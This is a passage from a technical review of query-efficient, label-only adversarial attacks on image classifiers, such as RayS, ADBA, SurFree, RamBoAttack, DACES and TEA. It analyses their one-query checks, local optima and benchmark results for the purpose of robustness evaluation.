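On each of 47 defended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, the combined method found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. The average difference was only 0.1 percentage points, but the combined method needed about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. As in BOSH, finding better starting points strengthened the attack more than cutting did. When Liu, Cheng and colleagues added the learned starting points to a standard gradient attack on four models, measured robust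 accuracy fell by 0.4 to 14.9 points. Discarding images lowered it by a further 0.04 to 1.4 points with the same number of steps per image. When they reversed the learned bias as a check, measured robust accuracy on one model was 24.8%, compared with 10.0% for random starting points and 7.8% for the learned ones.

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank images by their scores, but could rank them by boundary distance instead. Suppose the limit is an L2 distance of 1. An image whose best direction has reached 0.9 needs no more queries, one at 1.1 is worth a larger pool, and one that has settled at 4 could reasonably be dropped. But a search stuck in a poor local minimum also settles at a large distance, and dropping that image would wrongly count it as robust. On tree models, where a single Sign-OPT run can return a distance many times too large, this rule would often discard images that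 are easy to attack.

Discarding images is also unsuitable for measuring average distortion, because the average requires a distance for every image and the hard ones affect it most. Cutting directions avoids this problem because each image keeps at least one search until the end.

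## How can a single query rule out a direction?

After a pool is cut, the remaining searches still spend many queries measuring directions that turn out no better than the best one they already have. They can avoid much of this with the one-query test from Sign-OPT, which checks the label along a new direction at the boundary distance of the best direction so far. Sign-OPT combines the results into a slope estimate, but a gradient-free search can act on each result separately. It drops the direction if the label is still the original one, and measures the direction's boundary distance only if the label has changed.

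### RayS: one label at the best radius so far

In *RayS*, the block-flipping search introduced earlier, each direction is a list of plus and minus signs, and at radius $r$ every pixel value has moved up or down by exactly $r$. If the boundary were flat, at least one nearest adversarial example under the largest-change measure would have this form, because moving a value by less than $r$ would leave some of the allowed change unused. For real networks, the support is the empirical finding that gradient attacks mostly end at such points.

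An example with eight coordinates shows how the search proceeds. Let $c_i$ be the change to coordinate $i$, and suppose the label changes where

$$4c_1+2c_2-c_3+3c_4-2c_5-3c_6+c_7+2c_8\ \ge\ 3 .$$

With eight plus signs, the left side is $6r$, so the boundary is at $r=0.5$. The best of the 256 sign patterns matches the sign of every coefficient, which makes the left side $18r$ and puts the boundary at $r=0.167$. The search starts with all plus signs and measures the distance to the boundary in that direction to within 0.001. It then flips the signs of each half, each quarter and each single coordinate in turn. If a new direction passes the one-query check, the search runs a binary search along it between 0 and the old best radius.

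| Coordinates flipped | Best radius before | Distance along the new ray | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.500 | measured | 10 |
| 1–4 | 0.500 | no crossing | dropped | 1 |
| 5–8 | 0.500 | 0.300 | kept | 1 + 9 |
| 1–2 | 0.300 | no crossing | dropped | 1 |
| 3–4 | 0.300 | 0.500 | dropped | 1 |
| 5–6 | 0.300 | no crossing | dropped | 1 |
| 7–8 | 0.300 | 0.188 | kept | 1 + 9 |
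| 1, then 2 | 0.188 | 0.375, 0.250 | both dropped | 2 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.167 | kept | 1 + 8 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 in turn | 0.167 | 0.188 to 0.250 | all dropped | 5 |

The search finds the best pattern in 50 queries because it drops 11 of the 14 new directions after one query each. A binary search from 0 to 1 along all 15 directions would take 150. The reduction grows as the search finds better patterns, because fewer flips then help. It approaches a factor of ten when almost every new direction fails.

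Large blocks come first because neighbouring pixels in a photograph often need the same sign, so a single query can test a large gain. On ResNet-50, the median successful attack took 296 queries, too few to reach blocks smaller than about 590 of the 150,528 pixel values. But blocks can also hide gains. In the table, flipping coordinates 3 and 4 together fails because coordinate 4 needs to keep its plus sign, although flipping coordinate 3 alone later helps. Liu and colleagues (2026) call this gain cancellation. Their own attack starts from a smooth sign pattern and flips whole runs of equal signs.

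*RayS* reports fooling ResNet-50 on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per image and no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sign-OPT succeeded on 36.0%, HopSkipJumpAttack on 19.9% and OPT on 14.2%. The gap overstates the value of the one-query check, since the other three attacks come from work on L2 distortion.

### ADBA: two directions at one shared radius

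RayS still uses eight or nine queries to measure each direction it keeps. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) avoids these measurements by comparing two candidates at the same radius. It flips one block to get the first candidate and the next block to get the second, then queries both at the radius recorded for the current best direction. If neither label changes, it drops both. If only one changes, that candidate becomes the new best direction. If both change, the radius is too large to tell the candidates apart, so the attack lowers it, and raises it again if neither label then changes. The attack records the radius at which it selected the new best direction, which is only an upper bound on that direction's true distance to the boundary.

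The remaining question is how far to lower the radius. If each candidate independently has probability $a$ of crossing the boundary before the chosen radius, the chance that exactly one does is

$$2a(1-a),$$

which is largest, at one half, when $a=\tfrac12$. The best radius is therefore the median of the candidates' boundary distances. At that radius a comparison succeeds half the time, so separating a pair takes two comparisons on average, or four queries.

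Wang and colleagues estimated the median by fitting a curve to exact distances measured for 100 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50 (*ADBA*, 2024 preprint, appendix). Most candidates that beat the current best do so only narrowly, and the curve puts the median at about 0.73 of the recorded radius. At the midpoint, 0.5, each candidate would succeed only about 23% of the time, and the chance of separating a pair would be 35%, compared with 50% at the median.

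The four-query figure depends on doubtful assumptions. The two candidates share most of their signs, so their distances are unlikely to be independent. The appendix reports a statistical test of whether the two sets of distances follow the same distribution, and presents the p-value, below 0.000001, as evidence that they do. Such a small value is evidence that they differ, although the difference may be too slight to matter. The measured average of 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair doesn't reliably confirm the four-query figure either, because it includes pairs that the attack settled with its first two queries.

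Still, the method saves queries. The table gives results for 1,000 images per model, with the same limits as in the RayS experiment. ADBA-md uses the estimated median, and plain ADBA uses the midpoint. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Model | RayS, average queries | ADBA | ADBA-md | Success, RayS | Success, ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 470 | 237 | 198 | 100% | 100% |
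| ResNet-50 | 1,244 | 794 | 686 | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 672 | 449 | 377 | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ViT-B32 | 1,005 | 694 | 629 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 734 | 486 | 458 | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 670 | 361 | 311 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from the shared radius, and the median reduces them slightly further. The RayS figure for ResNet-50 is twice the 574 queries in the original RayS experiments, perhaps because Wang and colleagues attacked newer trained weights. But Liu and colleagues also found that ADBA needed about half as many queries as RayS on ResNet-50, averaging 249 compared with 522. On networks trained to resist attacks, ADBA and RayS had similar success rates within 1,000 queries (45.0% and 44.5% on ImageNet, 20.0% and 20.5% on CIFAR-10).

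In exchange for speed, ADBA sometimes replaces a direction with a worse one. In the eight-coordinate example, it starts with a recorded radius of 1. The first two candidates flip coordinates 1–4 and 5–8, respectively. Only the second changes the label, so two queries reduce the true distance from 0.5 to 0.3. The next two candidates flip coordinates 1–2 and 3–4. Again, only the second changes the label at radius 1, so ADBA accepts it, even though this raises the true distance back to 0.5.

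Wang and colleagues also tried a version that compares each winner with the previous best. In their preprint, this version needed 7% to 18% more queries on the six models and succeeded slightly less often, so skipping the comparison makes sense for an attacker who only has to get under a fixed limit. An evaluator who wants the smallest distortion has more reason to include the comparison, and should at least measure the final direction exactly.

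### SurFree: one label for a range of angles

RayS and ADBA both test a new ray at a distance they already have. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, choose the distance to suit the angle of the turn, and work with L2 distortion. Their search starts from a boundary point at distance $D$ from the original input $x_0$, in direction $u$. It draws a random direction $v$ at right angles to $u$ and looks for a nearer adversarial point in the plane that contains both. For a turn of angle $\varphi$ toward $v$, it queries

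$$z(\varphi)=x_0+D\cos\varphi\,\big(\cos\varphi\;u+\sin\varphi\;v\big).$$

These points form a circle whose diameter runs from the original input to the current boundary point. If the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line, the point on that line nearest the original also lies on the circle, at some unknown angle $\psi$. Then $z(\varphi)$ has a wrong label for every angle between 0 and $\psi$ and the original label for every angle beyond $\psi$, so a single query can rule out a range of angles. If the point at 20° has the original label, all larger turns toward $v$ are ruled out. If it has a wrong label, there is no reason to test smaller turns, since they would give points farther from the original.

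The attacker doesn't know whether to turn toward $v$ or away from it, so SurFree tries both ways at three angles, largest first: 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10° by default. With $D=10$ and $\psi=24°$, the first two queries fail and the third succeeds at a distance of 9.40. A binary search between 20° and 30° then approaches the best point in the plane, at 9.14. If all six queries fail, SurFree drops $v$, reduces the largest angle by 2% and draws another direction. Dropping $v$ does little harm on a flat boundary, because a direction that fails even at 10° could have shortened the distance by at most 1.5%.

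SurFree makes progress early because it uses no queries to estimate slopes. Maho and colleagues tested it on 350 ImageNet photographs against ResNet-18. Within 500 queries, SurFree reached an L2 distance of 10 or less on 44% of images, compared with 32% for QEBA, 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJumpAttack. QEBA and GeoDA estimate the boundary's normal vector but restrict the search to smooth patterns. QEBA overtook SurFree after about 3,750 queries, and by 10,000 queries its average distance was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree.

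Some of the early lead comes from the patterns SurFree draws its directions from. After 1,000 queries, its average distance was 17.2 with random pixel noise and 10.2 with mostly low-frequency patterns built from 8-by-8 blocks and scaled to the image's content. When it used smooth patterns spanning the whole image, as its rivals do, it led for only about 800 queries.

On a perfectly flat boundary, working through every perpendicular direction leads to the nearest adversarial point. On a smooth convex boundary, Maho and colleagues claim only that repeated passes reach a local minimum. On an uneven boundary, the six-query test can also miss a useful direction. Suppose the boundary is at distance 10 along the current direction and at distance 9 along a ray turned by 30°. SurFree tests that ray only at distance 8.66, where it gets the original label. If the boundary were flat, the 20° test would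 then succeed. But if the boundary dips only near 30°, all six tests can fail, and SurFree drops a direction that could have shortened the distance by 10%.

### When a ray leaves the original region and comes back

The check in RayS assumes that a ray with the original label at radius $r$ has kept that label all the way there, though it does not require a flat boundary. *RayS* states that the boundary distance of a direction that fails the check "can only be worse", and the derivation of ADBA takes an unchanged label to mean that the boundary lies beyond the tested radius. Neither is true in general. Suppose the best radius so far is 0.5, and a new ray has a wrong label between 0.20 and 0.26 and the original label from 0.26 to 0.6. The query at 0.5 returns the original label, so the search drops the direction, even though the ray first crosses the boundary at 0.20.

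Wrongly rejecting a direction never produces a false adversarial example, but it can leave the reported distortion too large. The risk is small in Sign-OPT, which turns the direction only very slightly, but RayS makes large turns. Flipping a fraction $q$ of the signs turns the direction by $\arccos(1-2q)$, which is 90° for half of the signs, 60° for a quarter and still 7° for one block in 256.

The first checks also cover the longest stretches of ray. Liu and colleagues found that, on ResNet-50, the boundary along the starting direction of RayS lies at an average radius of 0.518, about ten times the limit of 0.05 for a successful attack. ADBA starts at radius 1. At that radius, clipping to the legal range turns every value into 0 or 1 and leaves nothing of the original photograph, so the label there is little evidence of where the boundary lies near the original. Wrong rejections are therefore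 probably most common at the start, when the search decides on the largest blocks. Later the best radius is small, so a ray has less room to leave the original region and return to it within that radius.

No one seems to have measured how often this happens on the rays these attacks use. The closest figure is the 11% that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found for lines between ship images, and the rate for RayS could be much lower or higher.

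Two other studies show that a line can cross boundaries repeatedly, but not how common this is. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give a method for finding a network's exact output at every point on a line. They applied it to a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along one line where the advice was otherwise "weak left", they found a stretch of "strong left" that evenly spaced samples had missed. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes a single change to an image that produces different chosen labels as its size is multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the direction was optimised to do this. In an untargeted attack, the check can be misled only by a return to the original label, not by switches between wrong labels.

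To check how often RayS drops a direction by mistake, an evaluator could record every direction it drops, use Sotoudeh and Thakur's method to compute the labels along each ray up to the tested radius, and count how many rays had already crossed the boundary. The method works on any network built from piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLUs, and often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. Ma and colleagues note that attacks that search over rays have attracted less research than those that move along the boundary, which may be why nobody has done this.

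Before dropping a direction, an attacker could send a second query at a random smaller radius. Each rejection would then take two queries instead of one, and the second would catch a misclassified stretch covering a tenth of the ray only one time in ten. The extra queries would probably be better used on a few important early flips than on every direction.

### Local optima of block flipping

Even if every check were correct, RayS could get stuck at a local optimum, because it keeps a single best direction and accepts only flips that improve it. *RayS* defines a local optimum as a sign pattern that no single flip improves, and proves that the simple version of the search ends at one, given enough queries. The proof assumes that the search recognises every improvement, so if a check wrongly rejects one, the search may not end even at a local optimum.

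Two flat pieces of boundary are enough to trap the search. Take eight coordinates again, and suppose the label changes where either of these conditions holds:

$$c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4+c_5+c_6+c_7+c_8\ge 2.4$$

$$c_1-c_2+c_3-c_4+c_5-c_6+c_7-c_8\ge 0.8$$

With all plus signs, the first condition puts the boundary at 0.3. With the best pattern, which alternates plus and minus, the second condition puts it at 0.1. Starting from all plus signs, flipping any half or quarter worsens the first condition and leaves the left side of the second at zero. Flipping any single coordinate gives a distance of 0.4. The search therefore stops at 0.3, three times the true minimum. Flipping coordinates 2 and 4 together would give 0.2, but the search never tries that pair because they are not neighbours in the same block.

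Running RayS again on the same image gives the same result, because it has no random step and always starts from the same signs. ADBA is deterministic too. Repeated runs on one image showed how much Sign-OPT's results vary, but with RayS or ADBA they would give a false impression of certainty. The attacker has to change the starting signs to learn anything from another run.

Liu and colleagues compared starting directions for ADBA's search on a vision transformer, allowing 500 queries. The success rate was 75.5% from all plus signs, 76.5% from the direction of another image and 52.5% from Gaussian noise. The start therefore matters, but with so few queries the weaker runs may have been slow rather than stuck, since flipping large blocks does little to repair a start whose signs vary from pixel to pixel. On ResNet-50, the success rate of RayS rose from 89.5% with 1,000 queries to 100% with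 5,000, so most of its early failures there only needed more queries.

Robustly trained networks give better evidence of a lasting shortfall. *RayS* reports results on two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, with up to 40,000 queries per image and a limit of 0.031. After RayS, the first network still classified 54.0% of images correctly, compared with 50.6% after PGD, a standard attack that repeatedly follows the gradient. On the second network the figures were 57.3% and 56.3%. RayS therefore missed at least 3.4% of the images on the first network and 1% on the second for which an adversarial example existed within the limit. (On three other defences RayS did better than PGD, which is a question about gradients that a later section takes up.)

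More queries would probably not have closed the gap. The results levelled off after about 10,000 steps. Working down from halves of a CIFAR-10 image to single values takes about 7,200 flips, so by then the search had tried flipping every value on its own. A local optimum would produce this plateau, but so would wrong rejections or adversarial examples that need some pixels to change by less than the full amount.

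## How else can a stuck search be freed?

BOSH, the pool search of Xiao and colleagues, replaces weak searches with new ones that start from other directions. Other attacks run a single search but change how it moves, how many candidates it draws or where it begins. Such a change may take the search to another dip in the boundary distance or only speed up its descent into the current one. Distortion falls in both cases, but only a move to a better dip removes the error that a local optimum causes.

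### Moving small blocks of the image

Vo and colleagues designed RamBoAttack with their hard cases in mind. It runs three searches in a row, starting with a slope-estimating attack, either HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT. When this attack stalls, a gradient-free search called BlockDescent takes over. When BlockDescent stalls, Sign-OPT refines the result.

Every $T$ queries, the attack measures how far the distortion has fallen since the last check and switches if the fall is below a fixed threshold. BlockDescent's progress is more uneven, so when running it the attack first averages the fall over a moving window. The rule responds to any lack of progress, so it triggers at a local optimum, on a plateau or at the true minimum.

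BlockDescent starts from an image that already has the target label and pulls small squares of it toward the original.

1. Choose a step $\delta$ from the sizes of the differences between the current image and the original, using a fixed percentile.
2. Pick several random positions, each in one colour channel, and centre a small square block on each.
3. Move every value in these blocks by $\delta$ toward its original value.
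4. Compute the new image's distance from the original. If it has not fallen, discard the image without a query.
5. Otherwise query the image. Keep it if it still has the target label, and discard it if not.
6. When every position has served as a centre, divide $\delta$ by a fixed factor and start another cycle.

Step 4 catches moves that overshoot. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.04, a value 0.01 from its original ends up 0.03 away on the other side. The attacker has both images, so this check requires no queries.

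BlockDescent accepts only images that are closer to the original, so, like the Boundary Attack, it cannot climb a hump. But it can jump across one, because its steps can be long and need not follow the boundary. On the toy boundary of Vo and colleagues, a search stuck in the shallower valley sits near the point (0.1, −2.0). A sideways step of 1.45 takes it to (1.55, −2.0), which is also in the target class, although nearly all the points between the two are not. BlockDescent accepts this step if the original input lies far enough to that side. A step of 1.3 would land inside the hump, and the search would reject it. So $\delta$ has to start large, and BlockDescent loses its advantage once $\delta$ has shrunk. In 100,000 runs on the toy boundary, RamBoAttack always ended at or near the best point, though they again all began from the same place.

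Blocks may also help on real images because they let BlockDescent restore one region while leaving another alone. A slope-estimating attack changes the whole picture at once, so traces of the starting image remain everywhere. In hard cases, Vo and colleagues found that BlockDescent's remaining changes were concentrated in the regions of the starting image that mattered most for its label, according to Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the regions a network relies on. When the target class was "digital watch", for example, the search kept the parts that made the image look like a watch and restored much of the rest.

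The tenfold drop in hard cases mentioned earlier is for RamBoAttack relative to Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack, at distortion thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1. The drop is only about fivefold at a threshold of 0.8 and about twofold at 0.7, so many pairs end just below the looser thresholds.

Vo and colleagues also compared the attacks on 400 pairs where the Boundary Attack had failed and 400 where the other two had failed. RamBoAttack did better on both sets. But if an attack's result depends partly on luck, pairs chosen because it failed will look easier for almost any other attack. Vo and colleagues therefore ran the older attacks on the 115 pairs where RamBoAttack had failed. RamBoAttack still reached lower mean and median distortions, which is strong evidence that the gain is real.

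The best sign that BlockDescent reaches other dips comes from varying the starting image. A search that always found the true minimum would give the same distortion from every start. Over ten starting images per pair, RamBoAttack almost always had a lower average distortion and a smaller spread than the older attacks, so its result seems to depend less on which dip the starting image leads to.

Since each attack had the same query budget, these gains already account for the queries BlockDescent used. It is still unclear whether an attacker would do as well by stopping the stalled search and using the remaining queries on another starting image. On networks trained to resist attacks, RamBoAttack only matched Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack, so the extra stage does not always help.

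### From one candidate to a population

An evolution strategy draws random candidates around a centre, ranks them and moves the centre toward the better ones. Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) also adapts the shape of the distribution it draws from. If successful candidates tend to differ from the centre in certain coordinates, it stretches the distribution along those coordinates. CMA-ES is gradient-free because it uses only the ranking of the candidates.

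*Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) applied (1+1)-CMA-ES, the smallest version of CMA-ES, to label-only attacks. Each round, the attack adds random noise to the current adversarial image to produce one candidate, then keeps whichever of the two is closer to the original image. A candidate that fails to fool the classifier gets an infinite penalty, so it is never kept.

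The standard algorithm was too slow for images with a limited number of queries, so Dong and colleagues adapted it. They drew the noise at low resolution and enlarged it to full size, and they added a pull toward the original image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) calls the strength of this pull a critical setting. The result resembles the Boundary Attack, except that its noise adapts to favor directions that have worked before. It still keeps only improvements, so it can leave a local minimum only if a single random step lands somewhere better.

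DACES, which Duwe, Münz and Hoos describe in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, uses a population instead. In each generation it draws 23 candidates,

$$x_i\sim\mathcal N(m,\ \sigma^2C),\qquad i=1,\dots,23,$$

where $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ its overall size and $C$ its shape. It ranks them by distance from the original, with a large penalty for those that keep the original label. The candidate ranked $i$ gets a weight proportional to $\log 12-\log i$ if it is among the best 11, and none otherwise. The best candidate has 25% of the total weight and the eleventh less than 1%. The centre then moves toward the weighted average.

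For an ImageNet photograph, the full matrix $C$ would have about 23 billion entries. DACES keeps only the diagonal, which records how far each coordinate varies but not how coordinates vary together. It also searches over a coarse grid and enlarges each pattern to the size of the image. A grid of 16 by 16 cells in three colours, for example, reduces the search from 150,528 numbers to 768.

#### The widening start

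If the cloud starts as a small ball around the original image, every candidate keeps the original label and gets the same penalty. The ranking then depends on distance alone, which pulls the search back to the original image. Dong and colleagues avoided this by starting from a large change that already fooled the classifier, but the search needed many rounds to shrink that change.

DACES keeps the centre fixed on the original image and multiplies $\sigma$ by a constant factor in each generation until the cloud of candidates reaches the boundary, then begins the ordinary search. The paper says that one mislabelled candidate is enough to end the first phase, but its threshold, 95% of candidates with the original label, requires two of the 23 to be mislabelled. In either case, the search starts from a fairly small adversarial change.

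#### Three stages of querying

Querying all 23 candidates would use up 30,000 queries in about 1,300 generations. DACES instead varies how many it queries.

- At first it queries only the candidate closest to the original. If even this one has a wrong label, the attack assumes that the more distant ones do too.
- Once the closest candidate has returned to the original label, the attack queries the six closest.
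- When at least three quarters of those six have the original label, it queries the whole population. It can later go back to six, but never to one.

This saves about 13 queries per generation on average, enough for 80% more generations. Its assumption can fail because a more distant candidate may have the original label. If that candidate is not queried, it receives no penalty and can pull the centre in a wrong direction.

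#### Can a population leave a dip?

Whether a stuck search escapes depends on the width of the cloud, as the two-dimensional curve from earlier shows. Suppose the centre has settled in the poorer dip at 116°, and the search draws 23 new angles around it. An angle improves on the dip's distance of 0.79 only if it lies within 28° of the best direction. If the cloud has a standard deviation of 60°, at least one of the 23 angles falls within that range in 78% of generations. With a standard deviation of 20°, one does so only about once in 8,000 generations.

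A search can compare several dips when its cloud of candidates is wide, but a narrow cloud confines it to the dip it is in. DACES starts with a wide cloud that narrows as the search converges, so it does most of its exploring early. Its population of 23 candidates also differs from a pool in the sense used for BOSH, because the candidates all belong to one cloud with one centre, while the directions in a pool can descend into separate dips.

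#### How DACES compares with other attacks

Duwe and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 200 images per network, with 30,000 queries each. The competing attacks included the Triangle Attack, which finds each new point by adjusting the angles of a triangle, and CGBA-H, from *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023). CGBA-H searches along a semicircle, as SurFree does, but in a plane that contains an estimate of the boundary's normal vector.

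The measure is the area under the curve of distortion against queries, which is smaller when distortion falls quickly early on and ends low. Dividing it by 30,000 gives the average distortion over the run. The table shows the ImageNet results in thousands, and lower is better. "Robust" marks networks trained to resist attacks.

| Network | DACES | HopSkipJumpAttack | (1+1)-CMA-ES | Triangle Attack | CGBA-H |
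|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 108 | 123 | 214 | 191 | 378 |
| ResNet-101 | 114 | 130 | 218 | 203 | 435 |
| VGG-16 | 90 | 85 | 161 | 162 | 79 |
| Vision transformer | 214 | 218 | 380 | 381 | 103 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 170 | 244 | 331 | 306 | 287 |
| Robust ResNet-101 | 185 | 363 | 293 | 335 | 715 |
| Robust VGG-16 | 142 | 139 | 190 | 223 | 128 |
| Average | 146 | 186 | 255 | 257 | 304 |

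DACES has the best average and beats the other methods on all four ResNets. CGBA-H beats it on the other three networks, by a factor of two on the vision transformer, and HopSkipJumpAttack also beats it on both VGG-16 networks.

DACES's lead over CGBA-H on the ResNets is doubtful. In Reza and colleagues' experiments, CGBA-H had an area of about 36,000 and a median distortion of 0.62 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries. Another 10,000 queries could have added at most about 6,000, for a total below 43,000. Duwe and colleagues report 378,000, almost nine times as much. The same calculation for HopSkipJumpAttack gives at most 104,000, reasonably close to the 123,000 in the table, so a harder set of images does not explain the gap. Something probably went wrong with CGBA-H on these networks, such as an unsuitable setting. If it had performed as Reza and colleagues found, it would have beaten DACES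 there too.

The results are weaker on CIFAR-100, where the images are small enough for DACES to search over every pixel value. These areas are also given in thousands.

| Network | DACES | HopSkipJumpAttack | (1+1)-CMA-ES | Triangle Attack | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.2 | 5.5 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 20.5 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 56.8 | 26.8 |
| VGG-16 | 20.2 | 6.3 | 19.7 | 61.0 | 24.1 |
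| Vision transformer | 101.3 | 127.1 | 307.9 | 156.5 | 52.1 |
| Average | 40.8 | 36.1 | 90.8 | 85.3 | 32.0 |

CGBA-H has the lowest average area, although the paper's text calls HopSkipJumpAttack the best attack on this dataset. HopSkipJumpAttack is lowest on three of the four networks, where its areas are less than a third of those for DACES, but it does badly on the vision transformer. DACES comes third on average and is slightly behind (1+1)-CMA-ES on the same three networks, so its larger population brought no benefit there. DACES and (1+1)-CMA-ES also differ in their starting points, noise and use of queries, so neither table isolates the effect of population size.

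On ImageNet, DACES took a third as long to run as CGBA-H and a twelfth as long as (1+1)-CMA-ES. (1+1)-CMA-ES draws only one new image per round, so it makes poor use of a graphics processor. On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA-H took about the same time.

The most useful result for measuring robustness comes from combining attacks. For each ImageNet image, Duwe and colleagues took the smallest change found by any of the attacks. These changes averaged 1.44 with DACES included and 2.26 without it, which is 57% more (the paper gives 55%, presumably from unrounded figures). The other four attacks together had missed much smaller changes on at least some images. This fits the idea that a different kind of search ends in different dips, but does not prove it, because the other attacks may have been slow on those images without being stuck. A fifth run of one of the older attacks would also have lowered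 the combined average somewhat, and the poor CGBA-H results leave more room for improvement.

#### A jump at a fixed time

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) tested CMA-ES with a larger population in the label-only setting before DACES, which presents itself as the first such test. Its attack moves along the boundary with a population of 117. Tajima and Ono considered CMA-ES too local on its own, so they added a jump that replaces the fine detail of the current image with that of a fractal, a pattern generated by a formula.

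The jump comes after 1,000 queries, whether or not the search has stalled, because Tajima and Ono found it hard to define when a jump would help. After 30,000 queries, the jump had changed the average distortion by no more than about 4% on any of four ImageNet networks, sometimes for the worse. The largest improvement was on a vision transformer, where the average distortion fell from 3.08 to 2.95. With only 50 images per network, these differences may well be due to chance.

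The timing of the jump helps to explain this. Without a jump, the average distortion was still above 20 after 2,000 queries, so at 1,000 the search had barely begun and was unlikely to be stuck. Jumping late also has a drawback, because it loses more progress. In a trial on eight images, average distortion was between 6.3 and 7.4 when the jump came after 1,000 queries, and between 10.0 and 11.7 when it came after 10,000.

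### Reading an optimum from the shape of the boundary

Lack of progress is a slow signal that a search is stuck, because the attacker notices it only after using queries on the stalled search. *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind ADBA, uses the local shape of the boundary as a signal instead.

Their attack estimates the boundary's normal vector at the current adversarial point and mixes it with the current direction. Let $u$ be the current direction, $n$ the unit normal and $k$ the weight that controls the mixture. With weights $1-k$ and $k$, for instance, the new direction is

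$$\theta(k)\ \propto\ (1-k)\,u+k\,n .$$

As the weight $k$ grows from zero, the direction turns toward the normal, and the boundary distance usually falls and then rises again. The attack uses binary search to find $k_{\text{bridge}}$, the weight at which the distance returns to its old value. Each step needs only one label, taken along the new direction at the old distance. If the distance falls and rises just once, every weight between 0 and $k_{\text{bridge}}$ gives a direction with a shorter boundary distance than the current one. Wang and colleagues observed that the direction at $\tfrac23k_{\text{bridge}}$ comes close to the best of these.

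A simple case shows how $k_{\text{bridge}}$ reflects the boundary's shape. Suppose that, in the plane of $u$ and $n$, the wrong label fills a disc of radius $R$, and that the current boundary point is at distance $D$ from the original. For small turns, the formula above gives

$$k_{\text{bridge}}\approx\frac{2R}{D+R}.$$

With $D=10$, a gently curved boundary ($R=90$) gives 1.8 and a sharply curved one ($R=2$) gives 0.33. The best weight in this case is half of $k_{\text{bridge}}$, not two thirds. The two-thirds rule is therefore an empirical finding that depends on how the mixture is weighted and on the shape of real boundaries, so it may not hold for every model.

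Wang and colleagues also use $k_{\text{bridge}}$ to detect that the search is stuck. This makes sense geometrically, because at a local optimum on a smooth boundary, the current direction already lies along the true normal. The estimated normal differs from it only through noise, and turning toward the estimate increases the distance. No stretch of better directions remains, so the bridge should close.

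But the bridge would close in the same way at the true minimum. The signal depends only on the boundary near the current direction, so an evaluator cannot take it as evidence that a smaller change exists elsewhere. Escaping a local optimum requires something beyond this local measurement. Wang and colleagues report that TtBA outperforms earlier attacks in most of their tests on five image datasets, but those tests measure the whole attack, including the two-thirds rule, and do not by themselves show how much the escape contributes.

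### Starting somewhere better

An attacker can also try to avoid a poor dip from the beginning. In a targeted attack, the attacker usually picks one random photograph of the target class and runs a binary search from it toward the original. Reza and colleagues tried several photographs and kept the one whose boundary point was nearest the original. With one photograph, the search began at a distance of about 85 after about 20 queries. With 50 photographs, the starting distance was more than 30 lower, for roughly 110 extra queries.

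That is far fewer than the 980 queries that 49 more binary searches would take. It is consistent with the one-query test described for RayS, in which the attacker fully measures a direction only if it beats the best so far. If the photographs come in random order, on average 3.5 of the 49 after the first will beat the best so far, so 49 tests and 3.5 searches would take about 120 queries. From a single start, CGBA-H needed about 1,000 queries to bring the median distance on ResNet-50 down to 56, so the better start put the search several hundred queries ahead.

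Choosing among photographs does sample different regions, but the attacker cuts the pool to one direction before the base attack takes its first step. As with any immediate cut, the starting distance may be a poor guide to the final one. CGBA-H ended at a median distance of about 4 in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, so a difference between 85 and 55 at the start may be little help in predicting which photograph leads to the better dip. The attack then has only one search, and nothing frees it if it gets stuck. Reza and colleagues report that the better start makes the attack converge faster.

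*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents TEA, a targeted attack that keeps a single photograph and improves it before the boundary search begins. TEA finds the photograph's edges with a standard filter, then pulls the smoother areas toward the original image and leaves the edges mostly unchanged, on the assumption that edges do much to preserve the target label. In one example, 15 queries reduced the distance to the original by about 20% while the image kept its label, "bee-eater".

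When such a step over the whole image fails, TEA switches to changing random patches where the two images still differ strongly. It fades each change toward the patch's border to avoid creating new edges. After 25 attempts in a row without progress, usually after about 550 to 600 queries in total, it passes the image to CGBA-H. The patches resemble those of BlockDescent, but TEA uses them before the boundary search rather than to free a stuck search.

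TEA needed 251 queries on average to reduce the distance by 60%, compared with 845 for the next fastest attack. The table shows how this early lead changes once CGBA-H takes over, giving median distances over 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images, first for CGBA-H alone and then for CGBA-H after TEA.

| Network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.8 / 41.1 | 22.8 / 18.3 | 4.19 / 4.01 |
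| ResNet-101 | 55.8 / 40.1 | 22.5 / 18.9 | 4.51 / 4.56 |
| VGG-16 | 56.4 / 41.6 | 19.8 / 16.1 | 3.99 / 3.82 |
| Vision transformer | 49.4 / 38.5 | 18.6 / 18.5 | 4.64 / 4.96 |

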